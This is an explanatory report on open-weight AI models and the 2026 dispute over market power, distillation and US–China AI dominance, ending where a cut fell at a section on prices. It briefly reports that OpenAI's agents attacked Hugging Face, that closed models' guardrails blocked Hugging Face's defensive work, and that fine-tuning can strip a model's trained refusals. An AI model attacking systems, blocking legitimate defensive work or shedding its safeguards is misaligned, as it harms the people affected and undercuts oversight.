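# Open-weight AI, concentration of power and the case against single-nation dominance

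## What do open weights, concentrated power and national dominance mean?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Companies in China, the United States and Europe publish such models, while other developers keep their weights private and sell access over the internet. Governments and companies disagree about how publishing weights affects who holds power. Some argue that it spreads the ability to use and shape AI beyond a handful of firms. Others argue that it only shifts power to rival states or to whoever owns the hardware that runs the models. This dispute overlaps with another about whether one country should try to dominate AI. Much of the vocabulary is used loosely, and people arguing over the same release are often worried about different kinds of power.

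### Weights and what a download gives

A language model is a very large mathematical function that turns text into more text, and its weights are the numbers inside that function. During training, an algorithm runs the model on huge amounts of data and gradually adjusts the numbers to bring the output closer to what the developer wants. The final values store whatever the model has learned about grammar, chemistry or programming. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of these numbers, also called parameters. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the file is about 1.56 terabytes.

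An organisation with such a file and enough hardware controls how the model runs. It can keep the model on a private network, so that confidential data never reach an outside company. It can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of its own examples. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* notes that efficient methods can do this in hours on a single high-end processor. The organisation can also keep using the same version for as long as it likes. Customers of a closed service cannot count on this. When Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, retired two of them in mid-2026, every application that relied on them had to switch or stop working.

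Whoever holds the weights also controls the safeguards. A developer that runs a closed service can filter requests and suspend accounts, but these controls are not included in the weights. The French company Mistral warned of this when it published the weights of its Large 4 model in October 2026. The model refused 96.6% of harmful requests on average in the company's own tests, but, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), anyone who hosts it must supply the protections that Mistral runs on its own servers. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that fine-tuning can also remove the refusals trained into a model, at little cost and sometimes unintentionally, and that no developer can recall a model once it is public.

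Freedom from a developer's safeguards can also help a defender. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in July 2026, the company first sought help from closed frontier models, whose guardrails blocked the work. It then turned to GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*. (RedMonk is an analyst firm whose clients include Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM.)

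People who have only a model's weights can alter the model, but without the training data they cannot establish which sources it learned from, check those sources for bias or judge the copyright risk. They also cannot rebuild the model from scratch without the training code and a record of how the developer used it.

Making and running a model both take compute, meaning computing hardware and time. The compute used to make it is called training compute, and the compute used to run it is called inference compute. People who download a model don't have to repeat the original training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that training took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations for Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, and, more speculatively, 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5. Anyone who wants to build a successor, rather than adapt the existing model, would need training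 compute of that order again.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model still needs the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre processors, and several such machines to serve many users, as Tom's Hardware reports. Smaller models need less hardware but are less capable. One version of Inkling-Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, fits on a single processor. On a widely used composite of benchmark tests, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one processor scored 23 points below. Downloads reflect these hardware requirements. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date and those with more than 100 billion for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. People without the hardware have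 to rent a large open-weight model from a company that hosts it, although they can choose among hosts, which customers of a closed model often cannot.

### From closed service to open source

A closed model is one that people can use only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is a current example. It is also a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model can be closed or frontier without being both, although the best models of 2026 have been closed.

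A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the parameters. The developer may keep the training data and code private, and most do. Kimi K3 is in the middle of the range of openness.

Open-source AI, in the strict sense, is AI that anyone may use, study, modify and share for any purpose without asking permission. This standard definition comes from the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the definition of open-source software. It requires the developer to publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough detail about the data for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". The developer may withhold data that it cannot share, such as private medical records, but must still describe where those data came from and how it selected and processed them. AI2, an American research institute, releases the weights of its OLMo models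 together with the training data, training code and evaluation methods. The OSPO Alliance (2025) listed OLMo as open-source AI, and named Llama, Mixtral and Granite, three well-known families of downloadable models, as falling short of the definition.

Few prominent releases go as far as OLMo. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found none with the data information that the Open Source Initiative requires. Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, campaigns for open models, so it had little reason to understate their openness. Its report deals mostly with open weights despite having "open source" in the title, and many people in the industry use the term the same way.

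Openness also depends on the licence. Alibaba published a 27-billion-parameter version of its Qwen 3.8 model under a standard open-source licence but put commercial restrictions on the 2.4-trillion-parameter version. Such terms may be weak in practice. RedMonk points out that courts have not settled whether copyright covers weights, and Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models served Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence forbade it. Developers also differ in how soon they publish weights after presenting a model. RedMonk found that Chinese developers typically take 10 to 14 days, while American developers often take a hundred days or more, if they publish at all.

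### Distillation and the open-weight lag

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, records the answers, and trains a second model to produce similar ones. If the stronger model also writes out its reasoning, the second can learn from that too. Distillation doesn't require the stronger model's weights, so anyone who can query a closed model in bulk can distill it.

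Companies routinely distil their own models. Google's downloadable Gemma models, for instance, derive from its closed Gemini models. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's models, which usually breaches the terms of service. In September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They called distillation a legitimate technique but accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from American models. Mozilla described the claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude Fable 5 as "asserted, and unshown". The practice is not limited to Chinese companies. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train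 its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. If a closed model first reaches some test score in January and an open-weight model reaches it in May, the lag at that score is four months, which is Epoch AI's average for 2026. That figure describes models that hosts run on large machines, so someone who can afford only one processor is further behind than the lag suggests. To the extent that open-weight developers catch up through distillation, which means copying closed models, a short lag shows how fast they can follow but not how well they would do alone.

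### Four kinds of concentrated power

Concentration of power means that a small number of people, firms or states gain the ability to decide for others without effective checks. The debate about open weights covers at least four versions of this.

Firms can gain power over markets when customers and smaller companies have no good alternative to a few suppliers. One supplier's decision can affect another company's product, as when OpenAI announced that it was pulling its models from Cursor, a coding tool. Competition and antitrust law are the usual checks on this power.

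A government can gain more power over its own citizens than courts, elections or a free press can restrain. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, impose content controls on both open and closed models.

One state can gain power over others. @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026) recounts that an American export order on 12 June 2026 required Anthropic to stop serving Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not tell users' nationalities in real time, so it cut off everyone. An order aimed abroad also took a product away from the government's own citizens, which is one reason people confuse these two kinds of power.

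Finally, a small group can seize control of a state. In a hypothetical case, a few officials or executives use AI systems that only they control to do the work of soldiers and civil servants. They then no longer need the cooperation of people who might refuse an unlawful order. The possibility of refusal is a check on their power, and a country can lose it even if its markets remain competitive and its standing abroad doesn't change.

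A single release can reduce one of these and increase another. According to RedMonk, Kimi K3 costs roughly half as much to use as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and a third as much as Fable 5, so its release gives buyers an alternative and weakens American firms' hold on the market. It also weakens the US government's hold over foreign users, because an export order cannot disable a copy already on a server in another country. But a ministry that wants to search its citizens' messages can run the same model, and no supplier can suspend its account. A government that had relied on an American service may gain a lot from this, though a rich one with its own developers gains little.

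CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described a similar conflict in an overview written after the White House's AI order of October 2023. It said that open models could make users less dependent on a handful of technology companies, but could also help America's adversaries keep pace. Someone who cares mostly about the market and someone who cares mostly about rival states could accept both claims and still want opposite policies.

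How much power someone holds doesn't determine whether they hold it legitimately. Political legitimacy can mean the right to make binding decisions for other people (the normative sense) or those people's belief that a decision-maker has that right (the descriptive sense). A government or company can have one kind of legitimacy without the other.

### What counts as national dominance

A single-nation dominance strategy is a policy of gaining and keeping a lead in AI large enough for one country to set terms for the rest. Gaining that lead takes domestic research, chips and electricity, and keeping it tends to require measures that slow other countries down, such as export controls on advanced chips. Supporters often assume a winner-take-all race, in which whoever first reaches some level of AI gains most of the benefit and a lasting advantage. Someone who shares that assumption might still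 conclude that the race is too dangerous to run. A government might also want dominance for ordinary commercial or military leverage, even if it doesn't believe the race is winner-take-all.

Competitiveness is a more modest aim than dominance because a country can achieve it even if several others become equally capable. A government might, for example, want only good domestic companies and useful public services. RedMonk ascribes to China the goal of "AI superiority by 2030", which goes beyond competitiveness, but it is unclear from the phrase whether Beijing would use its lead to set terms for others.

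Sovereign AI is a country's ability to run and adapt AI without another country's permission, and many countries can have it at once. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code so that other countries can copy and adapt the model.

An alliance can also hold a lead. If several governments together control the chips, the developers and the rules, each can object to what the others propose, and none can set the terms alone. But if one member owns nearly all the models and data centres, its allies may have no more say than countries outside the alliance. The June order, for example, based its restrictions on nationality, so they applied to French and Japanese users too.

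Dominance through adoption, where much of the world builds on one country's models, is harder to classify, partly because different measures give different results. Chinese laboratories accounted for 73% of the tokens passing through OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to many models, and American ones for 19%, in the latest week tracked as of 3 December 2026, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*. Yet American models had 81% of app downloads in the third quarter. OpenRouter's figures mostly reflect developers who shop around on price, while app downloads reflect the general public. The Chinese position is strong at least among builders of large models. 华尔街见闻 reports that most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese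 ones.

Adoption of its open-weight models gives the leading country less control than adoption of a closed service would, because it cannot withdraw weights that others have already downloaded. It still has influence through the next version, because users may have come to depend on it and the developer does not have to release it on the same terms. Moonshot, for example, attached a more restrictive licence to Kimi K3 than to its predecessor, K2.

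## How did open weights become a dispute about national power, and who takes which side?

Open weights became a question of national power once Chinese companies began publishing models nearly as good as the best American ones. Until then, American officials had mostly weighed the benefits of open weights for small businesses and researchers against the risk of helping criminals.

### From Llama to Kimi K3

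Meta, the owner of Facebook, gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone leaked them within about a week. That July it let most businesses use Llama 2. A year later it published a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, along with an essay in which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended open release. By then President Biden had ordered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to study such models. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA (2024) considered restricting powerful weights, monitoring them, or accepting openness, and chose monitoring. It advised the government to collect evidence of harm, set thresholds that would signal a change of policy, and leave existing models alone in the meantime.

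In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model on several tests. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether developers would need fewer chips than expected. American export controls had kept the most advanced chips from Chinese developers, who, according to DW, concentrated on open models built on "good enough" technology. Yutong Zhang, the president of Moonshot AI, said her company could not simply add more compute, so it had to work on research and efficiency.

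The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research. The administration wanted those standards to be American. The following month, OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.

Other officials in the same administration were working on restrictions. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would in effect have barred Americans from accessing their models without a licence. The White House considered an order that would have made American companies liable for security breaches if they hosted Chinese models. Officials who feared regulation would slow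 innovation stopped these plans, but some of those officials later left.

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which it claimed performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5, then the most advanced model widely on sale. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) notes that analysts had not expected a Chinese model of that class until early 2027. K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable. A week later, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published a joint evaluation that rated K3's cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models.

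Washington reacted quickly and not entirely consistently. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes officials who defended open weights while accusing Moonshot of copying Fable through distillation. Moonshot denied the accusation. O'Brien's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had already made a broader charge against foreign companies in an April memo. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent now said that sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table". Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought Fable 5 came out too late to have much influence on Moonshot's K3. It also calls the use of export controls against an import puzzling.

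Beijing also had doubts about open weights. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. Such restrictions could keep K3's successors in China, and they were under consideration in the same week that another government was thinking of keeping those models out of its own country.

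### The letter of 24 July

A coalition around Nvidia and Microsoft responded to the talk of restrictions with an open letter. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing. OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend. Microsoft's later copy of the letter adds Amazon and SpaceX, and its list closed at more than 270 names. Although the letter is about American leadership, European companies also signed it. Mistral and the German company Black Forest Labs did so at launch, and Siemens, SAP and Nokia followed later.

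The signatories want AI to develop as open-source software did. Programmers in the 1980s shared code that others could study and improve, and such code now supports most of the internet and many US government systems. The comparison is loose because most open-weight models are not strictly open source.

The signatories next argue that America's leadership depends on how widely its economy uses AI, rather than on who owns the best model. Open weights help because a hospital or a start-up can adapt an existing model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. The signatories also expect open weights to increase competition among developers and among suppliers of chips, cloud services and applications, which in their view keeps the gains from collecting "in a few hands". They add that customers who hold the weights control their own data and cannot get locked in to one supplier.

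On security, the signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they still oppose prohibition. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that many outside researchers will find flaws that one company would miss. Closed models can also fail or suffer a breach without outsiders noticing, and if everyone relies on a few of them, each is a single point of failure. Hugging Face relied on an open-weight model after the July attack, which supports the point about defenders, but one incident can't show whether open weights help defenders more than attackers overall.

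At the end of the letter, the signatories ask the government to widen access to compute for start-ups and researchers, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also ask policymakers to distinguish ordinary distillation from the unlawful extraction of a competitor's work, which they would handle through targeted legal and commercial measures. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found only this defence of distillation surprising. It is close to the administration's position, though, since Kratsios had praised legitimate distillation while condemning the covert, industrial kind. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, notes that the signatories mention neither China nor Moonshot.

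### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. He wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban" and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were a public good.

Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government will build models more powerful than America's and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He names the Chinese Communist Party as the most capable threat but not the only one. This danger is the same whether or not anyone can download the models. The worst case might be a model that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry.

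He is also concerned, though less so, about people using powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and about models with serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. Here open weights do matter to him, because they may carry a higher risk than closed models. Safeguards and monitoring are hard to apply to them, and nobody can withdraw a release. But he thinks banning American businesses from using Chinese models would achieve little, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

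Amodei proposes three measures:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. China makes few advanced chips itself, so he believes that it cannot build better models than America's without American hardware.
- It should deter industrial-scale distillation. This needs much less compute than training from scratch, and in his view it can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the frontier, though not past it.
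- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should go through mandatory safety tests before release. For this to work, other countries would have to take part, including China. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons out of self-interest.

He accepts much of the letter, including its claims about access, customers' control and, for some uses, competition. He also agrees that targeted legal measures are the right answer to illicit distillation. He rejects the idea that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His counterexample is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

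The remaining disagreement is largely about who has to prove what, and when. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants developers to test for harm before release. Some models would presumably fail a compulsory test and stay unpublished, so a company can oppose a ban on open weights and still favour rules that would stop particular releases.

Some people doubted his account of Anthropic's record. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had claimed that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source told Axios that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models. The reporter Amrith Ramkumar said in PBS's *Breakthroughs in Chinese AI models threaten U.S. lead in tech race* that executives,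 including leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic, had warned about Chinese models and asked for a level playing field. None of this shows that Anthropic proposed a ban, since the closest evidence, the Axios report, relies on an anonymous source who could have been referring to other companies.

### What the parties sell

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggests that a company's source of income can help predict its position. Nvidia is the clearest case, because everyone who runs a model needs chips, so more models and hosts mean more customers. Forlini's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia, partly by designing their own chips, and that users of open models could replace the two companies as buyers. Amodei's chip controls would also directly reduce Nvidia's sales.

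Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the computing power that many users of large open-weight models need. According to UA.News, Counterpoint analyst Wei Sun told CNBC that open models may steer work towards companies' own cloud services and hardware, but that lasting revenue from this is uncertain. These companies also have interests in closed models. Google sells access to its Gemini models, and both Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic.

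Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, so it loses few sales by publishing a model. It gains if outside developers improve the model or if it doesn't have to pay competitors for access to theirs. Replit sells a programming service built on other companies' models and wants those models to be cheap. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could apply "some price pressure". DoorDash, which sends some of its work to Kimi, also signed the letter.

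OpenAI and Anthropic both earn most of their income from paid access to closed models, and both are preparing to go public. Cheap open alternatives threaten their margins. Yet OpenAI signed and Anthropic didn't, so income alone doesn't explain the split. Forlini suggests that OpenAI fears government control over which models companies may offer. Officials had delayed its GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but Anthropic fared worse that month, when the export order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. If the same business model and similar treatment can explain both signing and refusing, a company's interests are a poor guide to whether its arguments are right.

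Anthropic's proposals would help its business, because chip controls and action against distillation would slow the Chinese developers that undercut its prices. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, the company reached a valuation of $965 billion in May, and businesses were still paying its premium prices.

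Moonshot has investors to satisfy too, including Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan, and is reportedly preparing to list in Hong Kong. Its annual recurring revenue exceeded $200 million in May. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, explains that under K3's licence, a company that sells access to hosted models needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months. Moonshot can therefore charge large hosts while giving the weights to most users.

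### What Washington did next

The threatened ban had not come by December 2026. In early August the White House completed a voluntary arrangement under which companies submit closed models for review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the text explicitly rules out interpreting it as restricting open models after their release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, thought the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese AI models."

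Officials used narrower tools against China. An order that became public in October barred DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. In November the administration was considering a rule that would make American companies publicly disclose which Chinese models they use, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (Hindustan Times). One of the government's own websites had used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

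On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced American chips. Overseas data centres serving companies from China and several other countries must now identify their end users, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). The restriction is closer to Amodei's programme than to a ban on downloads, because it targets the hardware Chinese developers train on.

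Four days later the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation. In the foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they compare Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen accuse Beijing of using open weights to make other countries dependent on its technology. They also say an American frontier developer found that the newest model from Zhipu, the company behind GLM, could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That developer competes with Zhipu, but if its finding is right, the weak cyber results for K3 in July were reassuring for only a couple of months.

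The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They still support American use of open weights. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* describes their proposal for a national open-weight initiative with public computing power and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. That access would presumably allow some authorised distillation.

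American companies were already adding open-weight models. By December Amazon had released its first, and Nvidia had announced Nemotron 4, a new family whose first version was due in early 2027. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, but he returned after 11 days. Mint's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 4 as Jensen Huang returns as CEO* reports that the White House supported his return because it saw him as an important voice for open-weight AI.

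### Openness and dominance are separate questions

Most American supporters of open weights also want America to lead. They think wide use of American models is the way to lead, while Amodei would rely more on controlling chips. A country can pursue a lead with published or private models, and it can share its models with or without wanting to set terms for others.

| Party | On publishing weights | On national leadership |
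|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the July letter | In favour; against premature restrictions | Want American leadership through wide use |
| Trump administration | In favour in principle; narrower action against Chinese developers | Wants American models to become the standard |
| House committee chairmen | In favour of American models; against Chinese ones in government and sensitive infrastructure | Want to prevent dependence on China |
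| Anthropic | No ban; mandatory tests for the most capable models, open or closed | Wants America ahead of authoritarian states |
| Moonshot | Publishes weights; charges large hosts | Commercial reach abroad; no stated national aim in the K3 dispute |
| Chinese government | Promotes an open ecosystem; reportedly considering export limits | Wants "international influence" |
| Swiss public consortium | Publishes weights, data and code | Wants other countries to copy and adapt its model |

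"Leadership" is also vaguer than "dominance", and the signatories might be satisfied if the United States were merely competitive. Amodei asks for more, because his main concern requires the United States to keep its models more powerful than China's. He does not say that the United States should set terms for its democratic allies, so he isn't arguing for dominance over everyone.

Other critics object to what the two American camps have in common. *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, published by Truthout, a left-leaning news site that depends on donations, argues that the signatories borrow the democratic reputation of open source for products the public neither owns nor governs. Truthout also criticizes *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter in which employees of AI companies, including Amodei, asked for international tools to slow development. It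 warns that companies could end up helping to write the rules meant to restrain them.

Truthout accepts that open weights may give researchers in poorer countries some real independence from commercial services. But a police force or a large employer has the data centres, records and specialists to do far more with the same download, including surveillance. The workers who label and moderate the training data gain no ownership of the resulting model and no say in its use. Nearly everyone who runs a large model still depends on a few suppliers, chiefly Nvidia for chips and Amazon, Microsoft and Google for cloud computing, all four of which signed the July letter.

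## Does open release reduce the market power of AI companies?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up exclusive control of the model and the power to charge a monopoly price for it. Publication has much less effect on the chips, data centres and customer relationships that AI companies also depend on. Whether open release weakens the largest companies therefore depends on how much of their power comes from the models themselves and how much from these other assets.

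### Competition between hosts

Two hosts that run Kimi K3 sell nearly the same product, usually by the token, so customers can switch to the cheaper one. If a host charges far more than it spends on hardware, electricity and staff, a rival can undercut it. Hosts also don't have to recover the cost of training, because the developer has already paid for it. In theory, the price should fall until it roughly covers the cost of compute.

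Cheap open-weight models also limit what closed developers can charge. Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up* compares them to generic medicines, which push drug companies to cut prices on older products and work on better ones. Alderson expects a huge number of customers would switch if the leading developers raised their prices fivefold overnight. Many customers would still pay extra for a better model, or for a large supplier that guarantees its service and confidentiality.

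Switching can be easy. Lambda, a company that rents out AI hardware, publishes instructions for connecting Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to a customer's own copy of K3. The customer only has to change a few settings.

The same competition gives developers a reason to stop publishing, since they pay for the training and other companies sell the result. Moonshot responded with the clause in K3's licence that lets it charge large hosts. Meta did not publish the weights of Muse Spark, and Alibaba has offered some models only through its own service, according to Alderson. He also notes, however, that DeepSeek's licences became more permissive. Copies that people have already downloaded keep working, but they are worth less each time a better closed model comes out.

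### The supply chain, layer by layer

Publishing a model's weights does little to reduce Nvidia's power in the chip market, since a popular release brings Nvidia more customers. But it makes other suppliers' chips easier to use, because outsiders can adapt the model to different hardware without asking its developer. For example, vLLM is an open-source program for running models, and its *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) announced support for K3 on both Nvidia's and AMD's processors from the first day.

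Most organisations rent their processors from cloud companies. Customers of a closed model must use a cloud that its developer approves, whereas K3 can run on any cloud with suitable machines, including those of specialists such as Lambda. This gives customers more choice, but it probably also increases total demand for rented hardware, much of which belongs to Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) describes these companies' investments in closed developers as circular. Microsoft invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and both developers then spent heavily on their investors' cloud services. If customers moved from Claude to an open-weight model on Amazon's servers, Amazon's stake in Anthropic might lose value, but Amazon would still charge them for its servers.

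Open release has a limited effect on training, because a developer that wants to surpass K3 still needs a very large cluster of its own. Grogan thinks this barrier is collapsing. He notes that DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million to train R1, while Amodei had predicted in 2024 that frontier training runs would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because DeepSeek's estimate excluded earlier experiments and the purchase of chips.

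Grogan's other example is GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. (Pre-training is the first and traditionally largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.) But the later stages of training and the reasoning a model does before it answers also use compute, so a small company may still be unable to afford them even if pre-training costs less.

Publication makes the biggest difference to the weights and to hosting. The weights are no longer a trade secret, and many companies can hold copies, subject to the licence. These companies can then compete to host the model, which was previously a monopoly.

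Companies that build applications on top of models probably gain most from open release. They can make suppliers compete for their business, and they are safer if a supplier becomes a competitor. OpenAI could announce that it was withdrawing its models from Cursor, but it could not have withdrawn them if Cursor had been running published weights on rented machines. The applications' users also gain if the companies pass on the savings.

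Distribution, the last layer, is how applications reach the public. Google can put its Gemini models into Android phones, and Microsoft can put an assistant into Office. A new company with an equally good open-weight model still has to persuade people to install its product, and having the weights doesn't help with that.

### What it costs to run Kimi K3

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, the weights would occupy 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre processor, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill ten H200s. At 8 bits per parameter, they would occupy 2.8 terabytes and need twenty.

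The released version is close to the 4-bit case. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* explains that the company trained the model to work with 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onwards, so hosts don't need to compress it themselves. But the file is 1.56 terabytes rather than 1.4, so it needs twelve H200s. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* helps to explain the difference in size: the "experts", specialised blocks that contain most of the parameters, use 4 bits, while some other parts use 16.

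K3 uses only 16 of its 896 main experts for any one token, so it uses about 104 billion parameters at a time. This greatly reduces the amount of calculation, but all the experts still have to be kept in memory because the next token may need different ones.

The processors also need working memory to keep track of each conversation, and how much depends on the number of users and the amount of text they give the model. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a set of instructions for hosts, estimated before the release that running the model would take at least 1,680 gigabytes of memory. Twelve H200s would have 1,692 gigabytes, but H200s usually come in machines of eight, so the instructions call for two machines, or sixteen processors. Eight of Nvidia's newer B300s are also enough, although vLLM says that the model can "barely fit". Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more processors, according to Spheron,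 another hardware rental company.

Renting even the smaller set-ups is expensive. The prices below come from CoreWeave's *Instance Pricing*, a later CoreWeave price list, and Hyperstack, which ran K3 on 32 older H100s in July 2026. A month means 730 hours of continuous use.

| Hardware | Supplier | Rent per hour | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 H100s | Hyperstack | $64.00 | about $47,000 |
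| 16 H200s | CoreWeave, older list | $100.88 | about $74,000 |
| 16 B200s | CoreWeave, older list | $137.60 | about $100,000 |
| 8 B300s | CoreWeave, later list | $150.40 | about $110,000 |

Akash Network, which sells computing power itself, found suppliers offering H200s in August 2026 for $3.85 to $10.60 an hour per chip. Sixteen would therefore cost about $62 to $170 an hour.

Lambda's test of K3 lets us compare these rents with the price of using a host. Lambda ran 32 requests at a time, each with 8,192 input tokens and 2,048 output tokens, on sixteen B200s. The processors handled 1,492 tokens a second, of which 298 were output, or about 4.3 million input tokens and 1.1 million output tokens an hour. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so a customer could buy the same work for about $29. Renting sixteen B200s from CoreWeave for an hour would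 cost $137.60, nearly five times as much.

Lambda's configuration was not especially fast, so it makes self-hosting look worse than it has to. For example, it did not use speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together. In vLLM's test on sixteen GB300s, this raised the speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second. Processing more requests at once would also help. Even so, an organisation paying CoreWeave's price would need to process about 7,100 tokens a second, day and night, to break even on the same mix of work.

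A bank with confidential records or a company with heavy, steady demand might still rent its own machines to run K3. K3's release lets most other customers choose among hosts, but they cannot realistically do without one.

### What happened to prices

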